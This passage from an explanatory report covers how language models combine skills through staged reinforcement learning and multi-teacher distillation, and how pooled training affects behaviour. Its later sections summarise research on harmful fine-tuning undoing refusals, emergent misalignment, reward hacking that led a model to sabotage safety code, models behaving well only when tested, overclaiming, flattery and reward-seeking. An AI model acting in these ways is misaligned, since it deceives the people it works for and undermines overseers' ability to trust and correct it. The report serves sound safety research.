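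Making a model larger also doesn't correct a bad training mixture. A task that gets 1% of training may still get too little in a model ten times larger. And a larger model can't make up for information missing from a request, as with the two clients who want different date formats.

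## What developers and deployed systems report

Companies that release language models have to put many skills into one set of weights, and some publish technical reports on how they did it. These reports cover models with up to 1.6 trillion weights, far larger than those in most of the experiments so far. But they document how a company built a product, and include controlled comparisons for few of its choices.

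### Reinforcement learning in stages

*Nemotron-Cascade* (Wang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes the conventional approach as mixing problems from every domain in one run of reinforcement learning, and cites DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 as examples. The team, at NVIDIA, abandoned this approach largely for practical reasons. A program can check a maths answer almost instantly, but checking code takes longer because the code has to run, so the slower domains hold up a mixed batch. Answer lengths and the best training settings also differ between domains.

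They therefore trained their models in five stages, covering human preferences, instruction following, maths, code and software engineering. Over the five stages, the 8-billion-weight model improved by between 0.7 and 20.6 points on all 13 benchmarks for which they report the change. They also tested after every stage and found that later stages rarely lowered earlier scores and sometimes raised them. This is a better test than comparing only the start with the end, which would have hidden the later damage to maths in Ding and colleagues' staged experiment.

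Wang and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning resists catastrophic forgetting. Three months later, NVIDIA's report on the successor model, *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), qualified that conclusion. It found that well-ordered training stages still caused much less forgetting than arbitrarily ordered ones, but that some skills gradually declined as the team added training environments. Some of the training on automatically checked answers shortened the model's reasoning, which could hurt its maths. Training on strict instructions, such as word limits, made its answers less appealing to human judges.

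They solved the second problem by changing the order of training. Instruction training could damage the preference scores, but preference training had a negligible effect on instruction following, so they put instruction training first. In the earlier model, preference training had come first. They say that no order is best for every model, because the best order depends on how the model behaves after its initial fine-tuning. A developer can find a good order by trial when there are only a few stages, but the number of possible orders rises from 120 for five stages to about 479 million for twelve.

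Yang and colleagues also trained the model on multiple-choice science questions, tool use and structured output together in one stage, because they saw no drop in performance from mixing them and the answers took similar amounts of time to produce and check.

To repair the remaining drift, the developers added a round of distillation partway through, with three earlier versions of the model as teachers. The maths teacher was the version from before any reinforcement learning. In a run on maths alone, distillation raised the score on AIME 2025 from 89.9 to 92.0 within 30 steps, back to the teacher's level. The developers could recover this skill quickly because they had kept the old weights.

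Distillation also quickly restored performance on human preferences, raising a creative-writing score from 40.6 to 71.0 in 52 steps. Ordinary preference training needed 160 steps to reach 71.2. The 52 steps don't include those needed to train the preference teacher.

Four more stages of reinforcement learning followed the distillation. The model's IFBench score barely changed over the six stages after the instruction stage, going from 83.1 to 82.9. One of those six was the distillation, which included a teacher that was good at following instructions, so the result doesn't show that reinforcement learning alone would have preserved the model's ability to follow instructions.

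### Specialists distilled into one model

Other developers train specialist models separately and then distil them into one student model. The electronics company Xiaomi did this for a model with 309 billion weights. Its *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes a "see-saw" effect, in which improving one skill makes others worse, and presents this multi-teacher distillation as the remedy.

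Xiaomi published the student's scores before and after distillation, along with the best teacher's score on each benchmark. The table shows the seven benchmarks where the best teacher was a separately trained specialist. HMMT is a mathematics competition, SWE-bench Verified consists of real software faults to fix, Tau2-Bench simulates customer service, and BrowseComp requires searching the web for facts that are hard to find.

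| Benchmark | Student before | Specialist | Student after | Specialist's gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 89.3 | 93.9 | 94.1 | 104% |
| HMMT 2025 | 76.9 | 82.6 | 84.4 | 132% |
| LiveCodeBench | 77.5 | 82.6 | 83.2 | 112% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 67.8 | 74.2 | 73.4 | 88% |
| Tau2-Bench | 75.9 | 79.6 | 80.3 | 119% |
| Tau2-Bench (telecoms) | 92.7 | 95.0 | 95.3 | 113% |
| BrowseComp | 42.5 | 51.7 | 45.4 | 32% |

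Overall, the student gained about nine tenths as many points as the specialists had. Almost all of the shortfall was in web search, where the student kept less than a third of the specialist's improvement. That specialist was the only one of the seven trained by supervised fine-tuning instead of reinforcement learning. Huang and colleagues found that supervised specialists made worse teachers for phone operation, and the same may be true for web search, though one case is weak evidence.

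On the other five benchmarks, no specialist beat the student's own starting version, so that version served as the teacher. Three of these scores rose slightly or moderately, one fell by 0.6 points, and creative writing fell from 90.1 to 86.2. The student thus got worse at something it could already do while learning from the specialists, a small see-saw effect that the procedure was meant to prevent.

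The American company Reflection published a similar comparison in its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). It trained two experts, one for reasoning and tool use and another for conversation and safety, and combined them in a student model with 501 billion weights. The student matched or beat the better expert on 11 of 15 benchmarks. Its largest shortfall was on DeepSWE, a software engineering test, where it scored 40.2 and the better expert scored 43.4. The other three shortfalls were each less than a point, and Reflection notes that scores on long tasks can vary by 1 or 2 points between runs.

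Reflection first fine-tuned the student on both experts' training data and on answers the experts wrote. This did not recover the performance of both experts, but distillation closed most of the remaining gap. When both experts were useful for a kind of work, one chosen at random supervised each attempt. Both experts taught long-document tasks this way, and the student scored 78.7 on one such test, compared with 66.3 and 78.0 for the experts.

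Reflection also tested for what it calls "split-braining", in which a student keeps two sets of habits and switches between them according to how a prompt looks. Its researchers put hard reasoning problems inside conversational prompts and found no significant drop in reasoning. This is more encouraging than the results of Wang, Zhou and colleagues, whose students did poorly on tasks that needed two teachers' skills at once. However, models sometimes did not respond to small changes to the prompt, such as a request for a different output format, and the researchers needed stronger cues to bring out the conversational expert's behaviour. In a collective, a client's name in a request may therefore be too weak a cue to bring out what a copy learned from that client, even though it is enough to identify the task.

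Three other developers used the same method with more teachers. DeepSeek trained separate experts in areas such as maths, coding and instruction following, then distilled more than ten of them into one model. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that distillation completely replaced the mixed reinforcement learning stage used for DeepSeek's previous model, and that it avoids the losses that often come with mixed training or weight merging.

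The Korean company Upstage used twelve specialist models to train a model with 250 billion weights. Three covered reasoning, five tool use, and four preferences and safety, including when to decline to answer. According to the *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026), Upstage aimed to match the specialists, not surpass them. It therefore left out any reward for correct answers, which let it train on one attempt per prompt instead of a group.

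The Korean company Motif Technologies trained seven teacher models for *Motif 3* (2026). Its reinforcement learning covered 13 kinds of task, each with its own scoring method. The developers did not train one model on all 13 because some scores took much longer to compute or varied much more than others. They also wanted to keep separate failures from becoming linked. They grouped closely related tasks into six runs, which produced six of the teachers, and trained the seventh, for software engineering, by supervised fine-tuning.

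The table summarises what the seven reports say about combining skills.

| Model | Method | Reported effect on the combined skills |
|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-Cascade | Five stages of reinforcement learning | Later stages rarely lowered earlier scores |
| Nemotron-Cascade 2 | Six stages of reinforcement learning, with distillation from three teachers after the second | Some drift between stages, which distillation repaired |
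| MiMo-V2-Flash | Distillation from specialists | Below the best teacher on 4 of 12 benchmarks, by up to 6.3 points |
| Beam | Distillation from two experts | Below the better expert on 4 of 15 benchmarks, by up to 3.2 points |
| DeepSeek-V4 | Distillation from more than ten experts | Said to avoid the losses of merging and mixed training |
| Solar Open 2 | Distillation from twelve specialists | Intended to match the specialists |
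| Motif 3 | Distillation from seven specialists | Final model compared with other developers' models |

None of the five developers that started with specialist models combined them by averaging their weights. Upstage had earlier averaged the weights of four checkpoints from the same pretraining run. This is much easier, because the checkpoints had learned from the same kind of material and averaging them risked little loss.

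Supporting many teachers seems to be a manageable engineering problem. Upstage's system sends each prompt to one teacher, so the computing needed for feedback depends on the number of prompts, not the number of teachers. Upstage kept one teacher at a time on its graphics processors and the rest in ordinary memory. DeepSeek loads teachers from central storage when it needs them, and says it can support an effectively unlimited number.

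### Thinking and non-thinking in one model

Developers have also disagreed about whether one model can support both a thinking mode, in which it writes out long reasoning before it answers, and a non-thinking mode, in which it answers at once. Such a model has to produce very different text in response to the same question, depending on the mode.

Wang and colleagues report that the Qwen team first released Qwen3 as models that combined thinking and non-thinking modes, then returned to separate models in 2025. The separate thinking models were significantly better at reasoning than the combined models in thinking mode. For GPT-5, OpenAI used separate thinking and non-thinking models and routed each request to one of them.

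The Qwen result looks like negative transfer, but the separate models also came out later, so better data or longer training could account for some of their lead. DeepSeek-V3.1, which had both modes, reasoned about as well as the company's earlier thinking-only model, but that comparison has the same problem because the two were built on different base models and probably trained on different data.

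Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA made a closer comparison between two 8-billion-parameter models trained on the same reasoning data, one of which was also trained on non-thinking answers. They report that the combined model reasoned as well as the thinking-only model, and they dispute the view that small models lack the capacity for both modes.

They credit two choices for this result. The fine-tuning data included answers to the same general prompts in both modes, so the model had direct examples of what the mode should change. During preference training, half of the prompts in every batch used each mode, so the model kept practicing both.

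They made this comparison at one size, and the 14-billion-parameter model in their main results is thinking-only. The smaller combined model scored 90.2 on IFEval, a test of instruction following, while the larger model scored 81.9. But for this test they reported the better score from the combined model's two modes, which gave it an advantage over the thinking-only model.

More recent models have kept the modes together. DeepSeek trained separate specialists for three levels of reasoning effort, with different penalties for long answers, and *DeepSeek-V4* offers all three levels in one model. NVIDIA's second model also has both modes. Qwen's return to separate models is therefore weak evidence that the two styles can't share weights.

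This is a favourable case for sharing because the user or the software states which mode to use. In NVIDIA's first model, a short tag in the user's message selects the mode, serving the same purpose as the task label in the two-weight model. A client's preferences seldom come with such a tag.

### Missing comparisons

Most developers don't build a second version of a large model to find out whether another method would have done better. DeepSeek changed the architecture and data for V4 as well as the way it combined skills, so the model's better scores can't show that distillation beat mixed training. Xiaomi compared distillation with other methods, but only on one maths benchmark and one coding benchmark, both in areas where its student model matched the specialists.

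A comparison with other companies' models is even less informative about interference. *Motif 3* scored 40.6 on SciCode, a test of scientific programming, while the five competing models scored between 43.8 and 53.5. Motif 3 had a specialist in code and science. The specialist may have been weak at this kind of problem, or it may have been good and the student may have lost some of that ability. An outsider can't tell which without the specialist's score.

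Comparing a student's scores with its specialist teachers' scores can understate or overstate how much the student retained. A developer who picks the best of many checkpoints as a teacher will sometimes pick one that scored well by chance, which makes the student look slightly worse. Extra training can make the student look better. Xiaomi's method normally adds a reward for correct answers to the teachers' feedback, so a student that beats its teacher may have gained from its own practice. The 132% on HMMT therefore doesn't measure retention alone.

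Developers also choose which results to emphasise. Xiaomi says in its abstract that its method lets the student "perfectly master teacher expertise", but its table includes the loss of 6.3 points in web search. Xiaomi deserves credit for publishing the table. A company that found a larger loss would have had good commercial reasons to leave it out, so the published cases are probably better than average.

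All these developers also decided in advance which skills to combine. They designed the specialists, collected suitable prompts and had benchmarks ready to detect losses. The largest number of specialists any of them specifies is twelve, and most of these cover broad skills such as maths or web search. Motif Technologies says that its training and evaluation don't cover the full range of real tasks, and that performance can vary on tasks missing from both.

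### Learning from work in the field

These developers mostly made up their training tasks, whereas a collective would learn from jobs as they came in. Of the 320,000 tasks that Xiaomi lists for training agents, 230,000 have artificial prompts. Almost all the other training tasks for coding agents came from real problems on GitHub, a public site for sharing code, where the discussion and eventual fix are available.

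Office tasks are harder to obtain. Upstage explains that real ones are proprietary and that human demonstrations can't cover hundreds of occupations, so it generated tasks from public data, using a grid of 11 industries and 12 types of task. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* describes checks that discard a task if its premise contradicts its attachments. The generated tasks can teach a model how to prepare a spreadsheet or a presentation in a given industry, but not the unwritten procedures of a particular firm.

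Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in AI assistant, took a strong general model and gave it further pretraining and reinforcement learning for coding. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes scaling up training while keeping it close to the target domain as the company's main insight. This gives some support to the view that specialisation can be worth more than sharing. It is not evidence of interference, because a company that sells a coding assistant can accept losses in poetry or law whether or not they were avoidable.

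DeepSeek describes online learning, in which a model keeps learning while in use, as something for future research. In Xiaomi's idea of repeated distillation, the student would become the starting point for a new set of specialists, which would teach the next student. This is closer to the cycle a collective would need. However, the *MOPD* experiment repeated the cycle once and added no new domains, whereas thousands of copies returning from different jobs would bring back skills nobody had planned for.

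## Effects of pooled training on behaviour and safety training

Copies returning from different jobs would bring back habits as well as skills. One may have learned to flatter its clients, and another to report unfinished tasks as finished. Skill benchmarks seldom measure such habits, and some bad habits raise scores. In the four test environments of *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training*, language models learned shortcuts such as overclaiming that their answers were correct or behaving safely only when a situation looked like a test. In some cases, a model's ordinary performance score held steady or improved while the shortcut became more common.

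### Ordinary fine-tuning and refusals

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) found that a little further training could undo much of this. Training GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples, for less than $0.20, made it comply with most harmful requests.

Their results with harmless data matter more for pooling. After they fine-tuned the same model on Alpaca, a public collection of everyday instructions and answers, the share of harmful requests that got a fully harmful answer rose from about 5% to 32%. In the 7-billion-weight Llama 2 chat model, it rose from less than 1% to 16%.

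*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024), which has the same lead author, reported the same problem a year later. Training the Llama model to summarise conversations raised its compliance with harmful requests from 1.5% to about 23%, while training it on school maths raised compliance only to about 3%. The summarisation training also greatly improved the model's summaries, so a developer who tested only those would have missed the rise in compliance.

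They traced the fragility to the fact that safety training mostly changes the probabilities of the first few tokens of an answer, such as "I cannot". A small shift there can turn a refusal into a full reply. When they penalised changes to the first five tokens, compliance after the summary training stayed near 3% and the summaries were almost as good. Both papers used supervised fine-tuning on models from 2023 and early 2024, so the rates may be very different for current models.

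### Narrow bad training that spreads

Training on a narrow task can also change a model's behaviour on unrelated subjects. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant writing insecure code without telling the user. They then asked it open-ended questions about other subjects, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On eight selected questions, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, while the original model never did. Some answers recommended that AI enslave humanity. On a broader set of questions chosen in advance, the rate was about 6%.

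Training on secure code did not have this effect. Neither did training on flawed code that the user had requested for a computer security class, so the flaws alone can't explain the change. The model seems to have learned something about the kind of assistant that would hide the flaws.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), from OpenAI, supports this reading. It identified an internal feature that was most active on text from morally dubious characters, and strengthening that feature made an ordinary model misaligned. When the researchers trained models on mixtures of good and bad examples, the models' answers became misaligned only once 25% to 75% of the examples were bad, depending on the subject. The feature was already more active when 5% were bad.

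Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) investigated why the model doesn't learn only the narrow habit. In *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, they trained a model to give bad advice about medicine alone, but only by adding a KL penalty for changes in its behaviour on other subjects. Without the penalty, the model learned the general habit, which achieved a lower loss for the same size of weight change. A bad habit learned from one copy's work may therefore spread to other kinds of work once it is in the shared model.

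### Traits that rise with the reward

A trait can spread even if no one teaches or rewards it. Beginning in 1959, the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev bred silver foxes for tameness alone, and within a few generations they also had spotted coats and floppy ears. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) describes the same process in reinforcement learning. Training makes highly rewarded answers more likely, along with anything that tends to accompany them.

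Let s measure how much of the trait an answer shows, and let ω be the answer's probability after a training step divided by its probability before. The change in the average level of the trait is then

change in trait = Cov(ω, s) + average of ω × (change in s)

This is the Price equation from evolutionary biology. Its second term is zero for traits visible in the text, such as flattery, because a flattering answer is flattering whichever version of the model wrote it. The term matters for internal features, which a model may represent differently after an update.

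Suppose half of a model's answers are correct, and 60% of the correct answers but only 20% of the wrong ones open with a compliment, so 40% of all answers do. A training step makes each correct answer 1.2 times as likely and each wrong one 0.8 times as likely. The share of answers that open with a compliment becomes 0.30 × 1.2 + 0.10 × 0.8 = 0.44. The rise of 0.04 equals the covariance between an answer's multiplier and whether it opens with a compliment. If training continues until every answer is correct, 60% will open with a compliment, although the reward never depended on compliments. If compliments had been equally common in correct and wrong answers, their share would have stayed at 40%.

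The same calculation applies to a model that learns many tasks. The values of ω average to 1 on each prompt, so the overall change in a trait is the average of its changes on the individual tasks. If ten equally common tasks each raise the share of compliments by 4 points, the overall share rises by 4 points. If only one task raises it and the other nine have no effect, the overall share rises by 0.4 points. If five tasks raise it and five lower it by the same amount, the overall share stays the same, though a model that can tell the tasks apart may give more compliments on some and fewer on others.

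Soubki and colleagues tested the equation in a simulation where the trait didn't affect the reward but was correlated with answer quality. The trait increased when the correlation was positive and decreased when it was negative. It couldn't spread if none of the available answers showed it.

Soubki and colleagues then trained a language model with half a billion parameters on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each question came with a suggested answer, but the reward depended only on whether the model's own answer was correct. The share of correct suggestions varied between runs, from 10% to 90%. They then tested the trained models on 512 questions, each with two different wrong suggestions, to see whether changing the suggestion changed the answer.

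| Suggestions correct during training | Runs that ended up following almost every wrong suggestion |
|---|---|
| No suggestions | 0 of 3 |
| 10% | 0 of 3 |
| 25% | 0 of 3 |
| 50% | 1 of 3 |
| 75% | 2 of 3 |
| 90% | 2 of 3 |

The models trained without suggestions got 99% of the arithmetic test questions right when no suggestion was present. A model that deferred to suggestions could therefore have learned the arithmetic instead. Runs with identical settings ended very differently, so a developer could not have predicted the outcome from the settings alone.

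Unlike floppy ears, the habit of following suggestions directly earned reward during training, because it produces the correct answer when the suggestion is right. The experiment is therefore closer to a model learning a shortcut than to a trait spreading by mere association. Only the simulation isolates spread by association.

The Price equation's estimates came within 0.016 of the measured changes, on average over the runs in each condition. In a separate test on 15 internal features of a 2-billion-weight model, predicted and measured changes correlated at 0.98. The equation is true by definition, so these close matches mainly confirm that sampling can estimate its terms. It also needs the probabilities from after the update, so it explains a change between two checkpoints but does not forecast the next change.

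Reflection tried forecasting. The *Beam Model Technical Report* predicts how a behaviour will spread from its frequency before reinforcement learning, π, and its advantage under the reward, g, which is how far its average reward exceeds that of other answers in units of the spread within a group. Answers with the behaviour score g(1 − π) above the group average, and the others score gπ below it. Training pushes each kind of answer in proportion to its frequency times its advantage, so the log-odds of the behaviour, log(π/(1 − π)), grow at a rate of

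2κηg × π(1 − π)

where κη is a single learning constant for the training recipe, which Reflection fitted to one run. For the same g, the log-odds grow about 25 times as fast when half the answers show the behaviour as when 1% do. Reflection found that using both quantities predicted changes more accurately than the starting frequency alone. A collective could use such a forecast to decide which rare habits to watch, provided it knew how the reward treated them.

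### Whether varied training favours reward-seeking

Pooling changes which traits training selects, because a trait that raises reward on one task competes with traits that raise reward on many. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, gives a mathematical framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more common. It predicts that making training more varied, while keeping total compute the same, favours strategies that work across environments. One such strategy is reward-seeking, in which a model reasons about what its grader will reward and acts on that.

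To see why variety could have this effect, suppose a developer trains a model for 10,000 steps. If all the steps are in one environment, a trick that works only there gets 10,000 steps of practice. If the steps are spread evenly over 100 environments, a trick that works in only one of them gets 100 steps, while a strategy that works in all of them still gets 10,000, provided that practice in one environment fully carries over to the rest.

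*Physics of RL* presents an earlier, simpler model that makes the assumptions explicit. It classifies every attempt as reward-seeking or not and gives each approach its own skill level, which improves faster the more often the AI uses that approach. Both the tendency to seek reward and the skills can transfer between environments. With one environment, reward-seeking becomes dominant if it starts out more effective or if its skill improves fast enough to catch up. Adding environments strengthens whatever transfers. In the simulations, an AI that rarely sought reward at the start could still end up doing so if its training was varied enough. Multiplying the number of environments by a roughly constant factor offset each tenfold drop in the starting probability.

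That result holds only if reward-seeking gives an advantage on average and transfers at least as well as direct skill. The model also assumes that improving at a task directly does not improve the reward-seeking approach, which its author calls probably unrealistic. Readers objected that reasoning about the grader may take effort a model could put into the task itself, and that motives specific to a job may help a model think of the best strategies for it more readily. One reader pointed out that arithmetic also generalises well and has nothing to do with seeking reward.

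Evidence from real training runs is mixed. OpenAI and Apollo Research trained one copy of a model on invented documents saying that its graders reward list comprehensions (a compact way of writing a loop in code) and that EU law requires ordinary loops. They taught another copy that graders reward ordinary loops and the law requires list comprehensions. They measured how far the model favoured what graders reward over what the law requires by subtracting the second copy's rate of using list comprehensions from the first's. Rates of 70% and 40%, for example, would give a gap of 30 percentage points. The measured gap grew during a reinforcement learning run on OpenAI's o3.

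But when vigji (2026) tried the method on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, the effect did not appear (*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*). Neither experiment compared varied training with narrow training at equal compute, so they don't test the prediction about variety.

If the prediction is right, pooling could reinforce habits that help with every client much more than habits that help with only one. Averaging weights should have a similar effect, because it keeps what specialists have in common and dilutes the rest. If a thousand copies each learned a different client's procedures and all learned to please whoever scores their work, the eagerness to please might survive best. Careful checking and honesty about mistakes could also survive if the scoring rewarded them across jobs.

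### Varied training that preserves good behaviour

Several experiments have used variety to spread good behaviour. At OpenAI, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues used reinforcement learning to directly train traits such as truthfulness, fairness and willingness to accept correction. The training conversations covered fields including health, law, engineering and education, and were designed to put these traits under pressure or set them against competing incentives. The trained models scored better on alignment measures outside the training data and were harder to steer into bad behaviour. This result is compatible with Apollo Research's prediction, because the strategy that earned reward in every field was the one the developers wanted.

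The range of situations covered by safety training also matters. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic let a model learn to cheat on real coding tasks used in training. The model became broadly misaligned, and in one test it tried to sabotage the code of a safety project 12% of the time. Safety training on ordinary chat prompts made it behave well in chat, but it remained misaligned when working as an agent. More diverse safety training helped. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting also helped, and largely stopped the cheating from spreading to other behaviour.

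*Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* reports that models learned to exploit their scoring without becoming severely misaligned. Anthropic's main experiments may have had a different result partly because they first trained the model on documents describing possible cheats.

Small amounts of safety data can also protect a model during supervised fine-tuning. In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi and colleagues (2023) found that safety improved substantially when 3% of the fine-tuning examples demonstrated safe behaviour. With too many such examples, the models refused harmless requests that sounded dangerous. In OpenAI's work on persona features, a few hundred good examples were enough to realign a misaligned model. A collective could supply such examples without using its clients' data, so general safety training is easier to replay than training on a client's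 private procedures.

Soubki and colleagues suggest subtracting a penalty from the reward in proportion to how strongly an unwanted trait appears. In the compliments example, a large enough penalty would favour correct answers without compliments. They also recommend measuring traits throughout training. Both methods require someone to name the trait and write a test for it, which is easy for compliments but much harder for a habit that arises on a task nobody has examined.
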